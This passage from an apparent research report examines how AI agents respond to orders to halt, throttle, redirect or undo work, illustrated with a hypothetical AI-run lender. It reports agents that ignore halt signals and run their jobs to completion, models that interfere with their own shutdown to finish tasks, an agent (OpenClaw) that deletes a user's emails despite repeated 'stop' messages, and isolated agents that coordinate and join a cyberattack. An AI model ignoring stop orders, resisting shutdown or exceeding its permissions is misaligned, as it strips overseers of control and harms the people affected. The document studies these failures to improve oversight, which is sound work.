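decided by:    board of directors
sent by:       company secretary
purpose:       keep enough cash for the winter
acknowledge:   by November 30, state how many loans you
               plan to pay out on each day of the first week
```

Under the vague order, the lender could claim full compliance with a throttle while making 40 small-business loans and 45 farm loans a day. Under the message, compliance depends on how many of the 45 farms met the size test. If all of them did, the order covers 85 of the lender's daily loans, so the lender has cut only 15 of the required 50 loans, or 30%. If none did, the order covers only 40 loans, which is below the minimum of 45. The lender complied only if between 5 and 10 of the farms met the test.

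Other evasions fail too, and an assessor can point to the entry that each one violates.

| Conduct | Entry it violates |
|---|---|
| Making 99 loans a day | Maximum of 50 |
| Making 100 loans on half of the days and none on the rest | "Each business day" |
| Stopping altogether | Minimum of 45 |
| Making 50 loans on December 1 and 100 on December 2 | End date |
| Approving 300 loans on November 30 and paying them out in December on top of the daily 50 | "Counting them toward the target" |
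| Selling the 600 old loans to raise cash | "Past loans: no change" |

The entry on past loans is redundant, since a throttle leaves them in place, but it's worth including because a director who chose the wrong type of order may notice that this entry is wrong.

### OpenC2

Several industries already send orders from machine to machine, and their formats show which of these fields people have found necessary. The *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019), from the standards body OASIS, defines a language for commanding equipment that protects computer networks. In the May 2024 draft of version 2.0, a command needs only an action and a target, such as "deny" and a network address. Manufacturers may add new targets and details but may not add to the list of 20 actions.

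The 2024 list includes "stop", "redirect" and "restore", but not "throttle", "pause", "resume" or "delay". The four missing actions were in an early draft, OpenC2 Forum's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Description Document* (2017), where "throttle" adjusted the throughput of a data flow. A controller can probably still slow something down with "set", which changes a value or configuration. But "set" can also raise a rate or reduce it to zero, so the action alone no longer identifies the order type.

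Two of the remaining actions are narrower than their names suggest. "Redirect" applies to network traffic, not to an organization's staff or money. "Cancel" invalidates an earlier command, but its definition doesn't cover that command's effects. "Restore", which returns a system to a previously known state, is closer to a reversal, but only for things the system controls.

OpenC2 handles time well. A command can have a start time, a stop time and a duration, but the sender may give only two of them, and the receiver works out the third, so the three can't contradict one another. If the sender gives none, the command starts immediately and has no set end. A "stop" sent without any times is therefore a halt that lasts until somebody ends it. However, the field names are easy to misread. The stop time is when the command ends, so a person who sends "stop" with a stop time of Friday has ordered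 a stop that ends on Friday, but may have meant one that begins then.

Leaving out an optional detail can also widen a command. If a device performs several functions and the sender doesn't say which one a command is for, the device applies the command to every function that supports it. If a lender's agents followed the same rule, a halt with no stated scope would stop all lending. That may be the safe choice in an emergency, but the board should make it deliberately.

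The sender can ask for an acknowledgement, a progress report or a report on completion. The reply codes distinguish among a receiver that has accepted a command but not finished it, one that understood the command but refuses to authorize it, and one that lacks the ability to carry it out. The difference between refusal and inability would be very useful to someone assessing the lender, because the two call for different remedies. OASIS is less careful about identifying the issuer. It uses a single field for either the message's creator or the authority behind it, while the lender's message keeps the two separate.

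### Prescriptions in FHIR

FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records, maintained by the organization HL7. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2023) has separate codes for several ways in which a prescription can cease to be active:

| Code | Meaning | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| On hold | A temporary stop, which may or may not end | Some doses |
| Stopped | A permanent stop before the last dose | Some doses |
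| Cancelled | A withdrawal before the first dose | No doses |
| Entered in error | The prescription should never have existed | Possibly some doses |

"Stopped" and "cancelled" both end a prescription for good. They differ only in whether the patient has already taken any of the medicine, so a later reader of the record can tell whether there is anything to follow up. "Entered in error" is a warning that a patient may have taken the wrong medicine, but it includes no instruction for what to do then. A reversal at the lender would need both a mark on the loans the lender shouldn't have made and an instruction for dealing with them.

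These codes describe a prescription's condition. To request a change, software can use the codes in HL7's *TaskCode* (2023), which include "suspend", "resume", "change", "replace" and "abort". A doctor could use "change" to throttle a drug by lowering its dose, or "replace" to redirect treatment to another drug. "Abort" is vaguer because it covers aborting, canceling and withdrawing, "as appropriate for the type of resource", so the receiver has to work out which one applies.

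The lender's message gives a version number for its definitions because a code's meaning can change between editions. In an earlier edition of HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes*, an order on hold was "expected to continue later", but in the 2023 edition it might or might not resume. HL7's draft of the next release (2025) keeps the 2023 wording. A pharmacy that uses the old definition could keep a drug ready for a patient whose doctor may never restart it.

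HL7's *Cancelling and Modifying Requests and Tasks*, part of a draft guide, covers changes a doctor makes to an order that a laboratory or another provider is already carrying out. The doctor can cancel the task outright. If the two have agreed to coordinate, the doctor can instead send a request to cancel, and if the provider rejects it, the work continues. Letting the provider refuse is reasonable if a surgeon is halfway through an operation. A lender's board should be wary of giving its agents the same option, because agents that can reject a halt can keep lending. Without that option, the agents could still reply that they are unable to stop a particular payment.

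The guide also lets a doctor mark an order "completed" when the provider has done only part of it and the doctor wants no more. The doctor should give a reason, but an assessor who counted completed orders without reading the reasons would overestimate how much work providers had done. The guide provides a link from a replacement order back to the original, but what happens to tasks already attached to the original is still listed as undecided. The lender would face the same gap if it filled in "supersedes" but did not cover work in progress.

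### Military orders and electrical load

Battle Management Language was an attempt to write military orders that computers could process. It organizes an order around who, what, where, when and why, giving purpose the same status as the task. Even these simple questions can be ambiguous. "Where" could mean the unit's position or the place where it has to act, and an order may need both. None of the five questions covers quantity, so "reduce your patrols by half" has to go under "what".

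Blais, Reece and Ruth (2019) describe a successor, C2SIM, which its developers intended to replace both the coalition version of the language and a related format for describing scenarios. *C2SIM Specification*, an outline from the Dutch research organization TNO, describes it as a standard for exchanging messages between military command systems and simulations. It has a core model of the information to be shared and an extension for land operations. A shared model helps two armies' computers define a task in the same way. But how a simulated battalion handles an order is weak evidence of how a real organization would, because the simulation has no incentive to choose a weaker reading of the order, as a real organization might.

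Electric utilities have formats designed for throttles. IEEE 2030.5 is a standard for messages between utilities and equipment such as solar inverters, and utilities use OpenADR to ask customers to cut their electricity use at busy times. Both formats attach a start time and a duration to each instruction. With IEEE 2030.5, a utility can cap an inverter's output at a percentage of its maximum, which avoids any argument about a baseline. The utility can also set a default that applies when no instruction is in force, so it's clear what the equipment should do when one ends.

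OpenADR 2.0 can also express an instruction as a change from what the customer would otherwise have used. Somebody then has to estimate that usage, and a customer who is paid for the reduction benefits from a high estimate, just as the lender's agents would benefit from a high baseline.

| Format | Order types it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenC2, 2024 draft | Halt; reversal of a system's own state; redirect of network traffic; throttle only through a general "set" | A purpose field, apart from an optional comment, and general rules for work in progress |
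| FHIR | Halt; throttle or redirect through a changed or replaced order | A remedy for medicine the patient has already taken |
| Battle Management Language and C2SIM | Redirect, as a new task; other types if the task vocabulary has a word for them | "How much" and "what about past actions", among the five basic questions |
| IEEE 2030.5 and OpenADR | Throttle; halt, as a limit of zero or a disconnection | Redirect to another purpose, and reversal, since nobody can return used electricity |

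None of these formats would work for the lender without changes. Each suits the orders its users send most often, but all are poorly suited to a reversal that needs other people's cooperation.

### The Recuse Signal

None of those formats was designed for AI agents, but the draft standard that Munirathinam proposes, called the Recuse Signal, was. A server sends the signal to an agent as a line of text with the standard's name and version, a directive and some optional details, followed by a notice in ordinary English. There are four directives:

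| Directive | What the agent should do | Closest order type |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Withdraw before starting | Halt |
| Throttle | Proceed cautiously at a limited rate | Throttle |
| Warn | Note the advice, and proceed | None |
| Halt | Stop work already under way | Halt |

The optional details can include a reason, a scope, a reference to a policy, a contact, an expiry date and an identifier that lets an auditor match the signal with the agent's reply. For a halt, the standard lists reasons such as an operator's request, an exhausted budget and a freeze on changes. It has no field for a rate, so a server that sends "throttle" has no standard way to specify how much the agent should slow down.

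An agent that receives a directive it doesn't recognize must treat it as a deny. This cautious default is usually right for a lender, though a misspelled "throttle" would stop lending altogether. It's less suitable for a reversal. If a later version added a directive to undo past work, an older agent would stop without undoing anything, and the deadline for withdrawing unpaid offers might pass.

The agent ignores details it doesn't recognize. That lets old agents read new messages, but it could also weaken an order without anyone noticing. If the lender's board added "withdraw approved offers" as a new detail, an older agent would obey the rest of the order and leave the offers alone. Digital certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, address this problem by letting the issuer mark an entry as critical. Software that doesn't recognize a critical entry must reject the whole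 certificate. The lender could similarly mark details that an agent must understand before it carries on.

Compliance with the signal is voluntary. Munirathinam compares it to robots.txt, a file in which websites ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. He says it provides no security against an agent that ignores it, so its usefulness depends on whether agents comply, which he tested in four experiments.

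### What agents did with the signal

In the first experiment, agents had to log in to a server and report how full its disk was. When the server sent a deny signal, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models, each withdrew in all five trials, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its. Without the signal, the agents finished the task.

A larger experiment tested five models, with 20 trials for each combination of model and directive. The four models that reliably read the notice withdrew in 66 of 80 trials (82.5%) after a deny directive. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly produced garbled output and never reached the notice, so its results are weak evidence about obedience.

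The agents withdrew in none of the 176 trials in which they saw a throttle or a warning, so they weren't treating every signal as an order to leave. But the throttle had no measurable effect. No agent mentioned slowing down, and each model's average number of commands under the throttle was within 0.15 of its average without any signal.

Munirathinam suggests that an agent has no built-in sense of how fast it is making requests. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that an agent can hardly slow down a one-step job. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, needed only one command in 19 of 20 trials with a throttle and in 19 of 20 without one. A better test would give agents a long job and a numerical limit, such as ten requests a minute.

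Warnings also had very little effect. The agents were supposed to tell their operator about the warning and carry on, but none mentioned it in 100 trials, though in 12 of those trials Llama never registered the notice. A principal who relies on an agent to pass a message up the chain may find that it never arrives.

Munirathinam tested halts by giving agents a longer job, a health check of the server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, the agent received a halt order, either in the output of its own command or as a message in its conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped in 0 of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job.

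The agents never mentioned the halt when it came in the command output, and always did when it came in the conversation. They finished the job in both cases, and when they did mention the halt, it was often only in their final summary. An acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence of compliance. It would be more useful for the agents to state what they will do next, as the lender's message requires, and for somebody to check whether they do it.

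Automatic checks for acknowledgements can also go wrong. The scoring software at first searched the agents' replies for the word "recuse", and it recorded an acknowledgement in a trial with no halt because the server account's name contained that word. Requiring agents to quote an order number would make such false matches much less likely.

The last experiment repeated the halt test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 trials. GPT-4o mini again stopped in none.

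| Model | Withdrew after a deny | Stopped after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20, and 0 of 20 when repeated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 it noticed | Not tested |

Gemini was the least obedient of the first four models when ordered not to start work, but the most obedient of those tested when ordered to halt partway through. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. Each type of order therefore needs its own test, because a lender that tested its agents only on orders not to start would have chosen the wrong model for obeying halts.

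The evidence is limited. Munirathinam is the paper's only author and describes the measurements as pilot-scale. With 20 trials, Gemini's true rate of stopping could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The jobs were short and harmless, so an agent that ran two more read-only commands may have been wrapping up, though the standard forbids even that. All the agents worked alone, so the results don't show what happens when one agent receives a halt and has to pass it on to others.

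Munirathinam also tested a control outside the model that ends an agent's work when a halt arrives. It worked in all 120 trials, whereas agents on the same task stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120, with Gemini accounting for 20 of the 28. Because the control stops agents by design, its perfect score confirms that the software worked but doesn't measure the models' willingness to stop. Such a control suits a halt best, because ending an agent's work can't make it lend 45 to 50 times a day or find a buyer for old loans. The other order types still depend on agents understanding the message and acting on it.

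### Wrong entries, conflicting text and lost purpose

A principal can fill in the type field wrongly, and the mistake may do more harm than a vague phrase would, because the agents have less reason to question it. Redundant fields catch some of these errors. A director who wants a halt but selects "throttle" has to enter a rate, so she will either notice the problem or enter zero, which the form can reject. If she selects "reversal" when she means "redirect", she will have to specify which past loans to undo. No way of writing the order helps if she understands the form but has misread the accounts.

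Free text can contradict the fields. Suppose the type is "throttle" and the purpose line reads, "We are leaving this market for good." When the prose in OASIS's own specification conflicts with the machine-readable definitions, the definitions prevail. The lender's board could adopt the same rule for its orders. On its own, that rule would let the agents keep making 50 loans a day even when they can see that the board probably wanted none. The agents should therefore have to report the contradiction, and follow the fields only while they wait for an answer.

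The board can't rely on the agents to all settle such conflicts the same way. In the first Recuse experiment, some agents read in their instructions that the server's owner had authorized the check, but the server sent a deny. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials. GPT-4o mini and Claude Code withdrew every time, and the Claude Code agents explained that they gave the server's policy more weight. Either choice is defensible, which is a good reason for the principal to state in advance which source prevails.

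Rigid fields can also fail to capture an order's purpose. The lender's message limits the number of loans, but its purpose is to save cash. If the average loan is $40,000, 100 loans a day use $4 million. The agents could make 50 loans of $80,000 each and use just as much, while satisfying every line of the message except its purpose. An assessor could cite the purpose line to object, but a target of $1.8 million to $2 million a day would be better, since the order shouldn't rely on agents that profit from lending to notice the problem.

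A fixed vocabulary can convey some of an order's purpose. The 2017 draft from the OpenC2 Forum had two actions for dealing with a weakness in a network. "Mitigate" meant working around it with as little disruption as possible, and "remediate" meant eliminating it even if other work suffered. Both left the method to the receiver, much as a mission-type order does, but the choice of word indicated whether avoiding disruption or eliminating the weakness mattered more. Of the two, the 2024 list keeps only "remediate".

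Filling in more than a dozen lines also takes time, which a board may not have if money is leaving through fraudulent loans. The board could shorten the message by agreeing on defaults in advance, such as that a halt starts at once, freezes every payment the lender can still stop, leaves old loans alone and lasts until the board releases it in writing. A director who discovers the fraud would then need to enter only the type of order, the activity it covers and her name, and could add the purpose later.

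## What do AI agents do when told to stop, change or undo a task?

A board can shorten its orders so that they reach the agents in seconds, but the agents still have to carry them out. Researchers have mostly tested whether single agents carry out orders whose type is clear, so the results don't show whether agents can tell a halt from a throttle. Researchers have studied halts and redirects the most, and reversals and throttles very little.

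### Halts and unfinished work

The largest experiment on halts comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a simple task to do on a machine that was due to shut down before the model could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

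This is an unusual kind of halt because the agent itself has to stop running, and it only has to let something else switch it off. At the lender, the closest equivalent would be a technician shutting down an agent halfway through an application. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent that stays switched on would refrain from lending, or for how long.

The models' compliance varied with how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Developers usually put standing rules in a "system prompt", which a model receives before the user's request. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The lender's board therefore can't assume that an agent will put a standing rule to obey halts ahead of the task it is working on.

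Models also differed widely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critique of this research, says that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, but that most of the other models' results might count as evidence against widespread resistance. The critique adds that no significant harm was at stake. A model might take a shutdown more seriously if lives or money depended on it, but a lending agent would also have more reason to finish its work than a model doing math problems.

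### Did the models misunderstand the order?

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. It built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 trials with each of three instructions.

| What the team told the model beforehand | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
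| That allowing a shutdown came before every other instruction | 100% |

The team counted any action other than complying as a failure, even an attempt to hand in answers early, so the model didn't necessarily fight the shutdown in the 93% of trials outside the 7%. Palisade counted only successful interference. The last instruction also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown.

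Gemini still complied every time when the DeepMind team added that a newer model would replace it. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted shutdown in 500 trials each. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Gemini's written reasoning often included speculation that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive, but didn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

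Palisade replied that some of the models it tested still resisted shutdown even when told that it took precedence over all other instructions. It also said it had never attributed the behavior to a survival drive. Both groups think the models were mostly trying to finish their tasks, so they differ mainly over how much it proves when rewording the instructions stops the resistance.

A small replication supports part of each side's case. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organization, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with wording modeled on DeepMind's. Seeing no resistance in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the project tested only one model.

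Palisade's original wording was hardly ambiguous, however. It told the model to allow a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which most people would find clear. The models had two instructions and didn't reliably put the shutdown first. That is a different problem from not knowing whether "pull back" means a halt or a throttle, because a shutdown is clearly not a slowdown. For the lender, the practical lesson is to write that a halt takes priority over unfinished applications, even if that seems obvious.

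### The OpenClaw emails

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, whom PC Gamer describes as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence. Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. Over the next few minutes she sent these messages from her phone:

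| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Ambiguity explains very little of this. The word "that" in the 6:01 message is arguably unclear, but "don't do anything" specifies both the type of order and its scope. The original instruction was clear too. According to Yue, the agent lost that instruction during compaction, when software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory. The same setup had worked on a smaller inbox.

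The agent gave a different account. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the agent had remembered all along, because her question repeated the instruction. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent didn't act on the later messages, either. It may not have received them until it finished a batch of work, or it may have received them and carried on.

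The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator suggested using the command "/stop". If that command would have worked, the agent's software recognized a fixed term for a halt that Yue didn't know. But agent software can also fail to enforce a stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none fully prevented actions from taking effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

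This was a single incident, and the public record doesn't settle its cause, but the incident suggests two precautions for the lender. The board should store a halt order where compaction can't remove it, since the halt may have to last for months. After ordering a halt, the board should also check whether payments have stopped leaving the bank, because they may continue even if a screen labels them "cancelled".

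### Redirects in the middle of a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested small redirects with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on shopping sites, maps, forums and similar websites. The agent starts with an incomplete or incorrect request. About 60% of the way through, the user adds a missing detail, corrects a wrong one or retracts an unnecessary one. The agent succeeds if it completes the corrected task.

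The researchers counted successes by the number of actions an agent took after the message. These are the approximate results for added details:

| Model | Success within 10 actions | Success within 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not stated | 30% |
| Qwen3 | Not stated | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Not stated | 23% |

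Agents that adapted usually did so quickly, and extra time helped little after about ten actions. If one of the lender's agents hasn't switched to farm loans soon after a redirect, a second order may help more than waiting.

Some of these successes would have happened without the message. Opus completed 85 of the 165 tasks when the user retracted a detail, but it also completed 50 when the retraction never arrived. For revisions, it completed 89 with the message and 4 without it. Retractions are a poor test of obedience because an agent can ignore many of them and still give the right answer. (Captions in the paper's appendix swap two labels, so these counts follow its main text.)

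The failures are harder to interpret because Zou and colleagues compared agents that received the message with agents that never did, but not with agents that had the correct request from the start. We can't tell how many of Opus's failures came from the change of instructions and how many from the difficulty of the tasks.

In one example of a failed redirect, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. The agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form, and then report times for the wrong route. The lender's agents could similarly say they now serve farms while still judging applicants by the old criteria for shops.

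Agents found it harder to follow several changes in a row. In a separate test, the user sent up to three messages that mixed additions, revisions and retractions. Opus's success rate rose to 42% after the third message, since each message supplied something it needed, but DeepSeek did slightly worse after three messages than after two. A board that sends a composite order one clause at a time might have the same problem.

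The paper also concludes that smaller models cope worse with later interruptions. The evidence for this is doubtful because the paper's table gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical results on every website at three of the four interruption points, which is almost certainly a copying error. Opus, whose figures don't have this problem, succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came early and 57% when it came late.

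InterruptBench doesn't test halts, because the agent always has a task to finish. It doesn't test reversals either, because its interruptions are designed never to invalidate progress already made, and a "retraction" only removes a detail from the request.

### Undoing finished steps

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presents StreamBench, the benchmark that comes closest to testing a reversal. An agent is given a task of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and uses simulated tools to send emails, book venues and make payments. It then receives a message that contradicts something it has already done and can't simply erase. For example, the user might replace an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal for the dinner.

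The researchers compared five ways of handling such a message. A separate AI model scored the results from 1 to 5, looking at what the agent had actually sent, booked and paid as well as what it claimed. These are the scores for DeepSeek-V3 on three of the five kinds of message:

| How the system handled the change | Added requirement | Replaced requirement | Cancelled requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
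| The agent knew about it from the start | 3.94 | 3.68 | 4.94 |
| A program undid everything and the agent started again | 3.34 | 3.08 | 3.46 |
| A program undid only the conflicting work | 3.60 | 2.93 | 2.94 |
| The agent read the message and carried on without undoing anything | 3.63 | 2.72 | 2.80 |
| The system discarded the message | 3.19 | 1.50 | 2.06 |

Cancelling a requirement is more like a reversal than replacing or adding one. An agent that knew about the cancellation beforehand scored almost full marks, but the best method for handling it after the fact scored 3.46, about 1.5 points lower. The equivalent loss was 0.6 points for a replaced requirement and 0.3 for an added one. Undoing work seems to be harder than changing direction, even when the emails and bookings are simulated.

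Starting again threw away about 11 completed steps per run, compared with fewer than one for the selective method, though their overall scores were similar. Starting again did better on cancellations, but each method had only 144 runs across all five kinds of message, so that difference may be due to chance.

In both methods that undid anything, a program outside the agent managed the process. StreamBench therefore shows how well a recovery procedure works, but not whether an agent would undo its own work if a principal told it to.

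Zhai and colleagues also propose a measure of how easily an agent can adapt, the share of its tools whose actions change nothing or can be undone exactly. A lender could calculate this before any order arrives, but the result might be falsely reassuring. If its agents have 20 tools and only the one that pays out money takes actions that can't be undone, the lender scores 95%, even though that tool does nearly everything a board might later want reversed.

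*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents recover when a system fails during a task, not how they respond to an order to undo something. In the main experiment, the agent's action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 84% of trials when nothing went wrong. In the trials they could complete normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. When agents just tried again, they duplicated the action in 53% of trials, as a lender would by paying the same borrower twice.

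This matters for reversals because agents can't undo a payment they don't know they made. Giving each action a unique key prevented all duplicates on the three tasks where the receiving system checked for the key. Sah and colleagues also list a failure during the undoing as a possible fault, but their experiments don't cover it. At the lender, that would be a loan sale that fails after the buyer has paid but before the loan has been transferred.

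Other research leaves the decision to undo with the agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool an agent can use when its current approach no longer seems worth continuing. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's working memory and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, so it can try again with what it has learned. Both help an agent abandon a failing plan. A board that wants 600 profitable loans undone is asking its agents to give up work they consider a success, which may be much harder.

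### Throttles and newer models

The Recuse Signal experiments appear to be the only ones here that tested a throttle, and the agents didn't measurably slow down. StreamBench and InterruptBench didn't test one. A better test would run long enough to show whether an agent returned to its old pace. Without such a test, there is little basis for predicting whether the lender's agents would keep to 50 loans a day all winter.

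Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. The UndoBench researchers repeated their comparison with newer commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, and again found that agents were better at completing tasks than at recovering from faults. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, some built on 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 1,072 scenarios. An AI judge rated the agents' behavior unsafe in 47% of episodes on average. But the study's published categories combine failures to respond to interruption with failures involving monitoring, correction and audits, so they can't be used to separate halts from other orders.

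None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which came out in June and July 2026. More capable models may not obey better. In InterruptBench, the strongest model adapted best to new instructions, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* says the most capable models it tested were the three that resisted shutdown most often. Greater ability could make models better at following redirects without making them halt more reliably.

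### When an order passes through many agents

The biggest gap in these experiments on models is that they test one agent at a time. At an AI-run lender, the board's order might go to a coordinating agent, then to supervisors, then to the agents that make loans. The coordinator or a supervisor could fail to pass it on, or could change "halt until released" to "reduce lending for now". The teams that Shen and colleagues studied lost constraints in a similar way, but those constraints were standing rules, not new orders.

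Suppose one coordinator passes orders to four supervisors, each with five lending agents, and each lending agent makes five loans a day. Every agent passes on or obeys a halt 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| How the halt travels | Chance that a given lending agent stops | Expected loans still made each day | Chance that all lending stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to all 20 lending agents | 95% | 5 | 36% |
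| Through the coordinator and supervisors | 86% | 14 | 28% |

Agents that each look reliable on their own can therefore form an organization that usually fails to halt completely. This assumes that the agents fail independently. If they all ran on one model and failed in the same circumstances, the lender might stop entirely 95% of the time and ignore the halt the other 5%. Tests on single agents can't show which pattern to expect.

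Perez analyzed 1,213 real incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. He also warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defenses before anyone had traced it to OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed an order to halt. It shows that agents can spread a plan among themselves without all of them joining in, and an order from a board of directors might spread just as unevenly.

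## How should compliance be scored when the order type cannot be settled?

When an order spreads unevenly among a lender's agents, some may stop making loans while others only slow down. An assessor can't tell which of them obeyed without knowing the order type, and sometimes nobody can establish it. The board may have been split when it voted for "pull back", and its minutes may record only those words. Directors can explain later what they meant, but by then they know how the lending turned out, and a director embarrassed by the month's losses has a reason to remember ordering a halt.

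An assessor in this position could follow any of five rules. The table applies them to the original lender, which cut small-business loans from 100 a day to 40, moved 45 loans a day to farms and undid none of the 600 old loans. The table assumes that the agents never asked the board what it meant.

| Rule | The lender's result |
|---|---|
| Report the range of scores across plausible readings | 0% to 100% |
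| Average the scores, weighted by how likely each reading is | 64.5% |
| Use the strictest reading | 0% |
| Use the most lenient reading | 100% |
| Exclude the order, and score only whether the agents sought clarification | No compliance score, and a failure to ask |

"Strictest" here means the reading that gives the lowest score. It could also mean the reading that requires the most change in conduct, which is the halt by the earlier 30-day count of affected loans. The halt would give the lender a score of 60%. The assessor should announce which definition applies before seeing any results.

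### How far the average moves

The average above uses a probability of 0.5 for a halt, 0.3 for a throttle, and 0.1 each for a redirect and a reversal:

(0.5 × 60) + (0.3 × 100) + (0.1 × 45) + (0.1 × 0) = 64.5

Other weights give very different results for the same conduct.

| Halt | Throttle | Redirect | Reversal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 64.5% |
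| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 44.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 20.5% |

Shifting 0.1 of probability from one type to another moves the average by a tenth of the gap between their scores. Shifting that much from halt to throttle adds 4 points, while shifting it from throttle to reversal subtracts 10. The assessor therefore has to estimate the probability of a reversal carefully, even if hardly anyone thinks the board ordered one.

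The average also depends on how the assessor scored each order type. If a halt earns no partial credit, as in Munirathinam's experiments, the lender's score for a halt drops from 60% to zero and the average to 34.5%.

Even with perfect weights, the average of 64.5% doesn't match the lender's score under any of the four order types. Its board may have got everything it asked for or nothing. A second lender that scored 64.5% under every type would have the same average, but its board would know how fully its order had been carried out.

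Averages work better across many orders than for a single order. If a regulator scores 500 ambiguous orders and its weights are right on average, most of the individual errors will cancel out. The errors will add up instead if the weights consistently favor the throttle reading.

### What a range can establish

Statisticians have a similar problem, which they call partial identification. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a quantity is partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from sampling error. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the data lack the information needed to choose between two values. An assessor could likewise examine every loan the lender makes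 for ten years without learning what the board meant by "pull back". A recording of the board's meeting might help, because it is a different kind of data.

Manski treats every conclusion as the product of data and assumptions, and holds that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. The lender's range narrows as the assessor assumes more:

| What the assessor assumes about the order | The lender's range |
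|---|---|
| It was one of the four types | 0% to 100% |
| It didn't cover the old loans | 45% to 100% |
| It was either a halt or a throttle | 60% to 100% |
| It was a throttle to between 20 and 50 loans a day | 75% to 100% |
| It was a throttle to 50 loans a day | 100% |

The last row gives an exact score only because the assessor has assumed both the type and the target. Manski calls such exactness "incredible certitude" when the assumptions lack support. He also describes "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions made from different assumptions. A lender that claims 100% and a director who insists on 0% disagree in much the same way.

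With the formulas and the target of 50 fixed, the lender's score can only be 0%, 45%, 60% or 100%. The assessor should list all four scores, because a range of 0% to 100% would suggest that other scores, such as 20%, were possible.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* recounts that Cochran tried worst-case ranges for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and abandoned them because the results were so conservative, meaning the ranges were too wide to use. The width depends on the lender's conduct as well as on the order, so the range won't always be as wide as 0% to 100%. Suppose a second lender receives the same order and goes from 100 loans a day to 99, moves nothing to farms and undoes nothing. It scores 1% on a halt, 2% on a throttle to 50, and 0% on a redirect or a reversal. As long as nobody accepts a throttle to 99 as a plausible reading, the assessor can conclude that this lender disobeyed,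 whatever the board meant.

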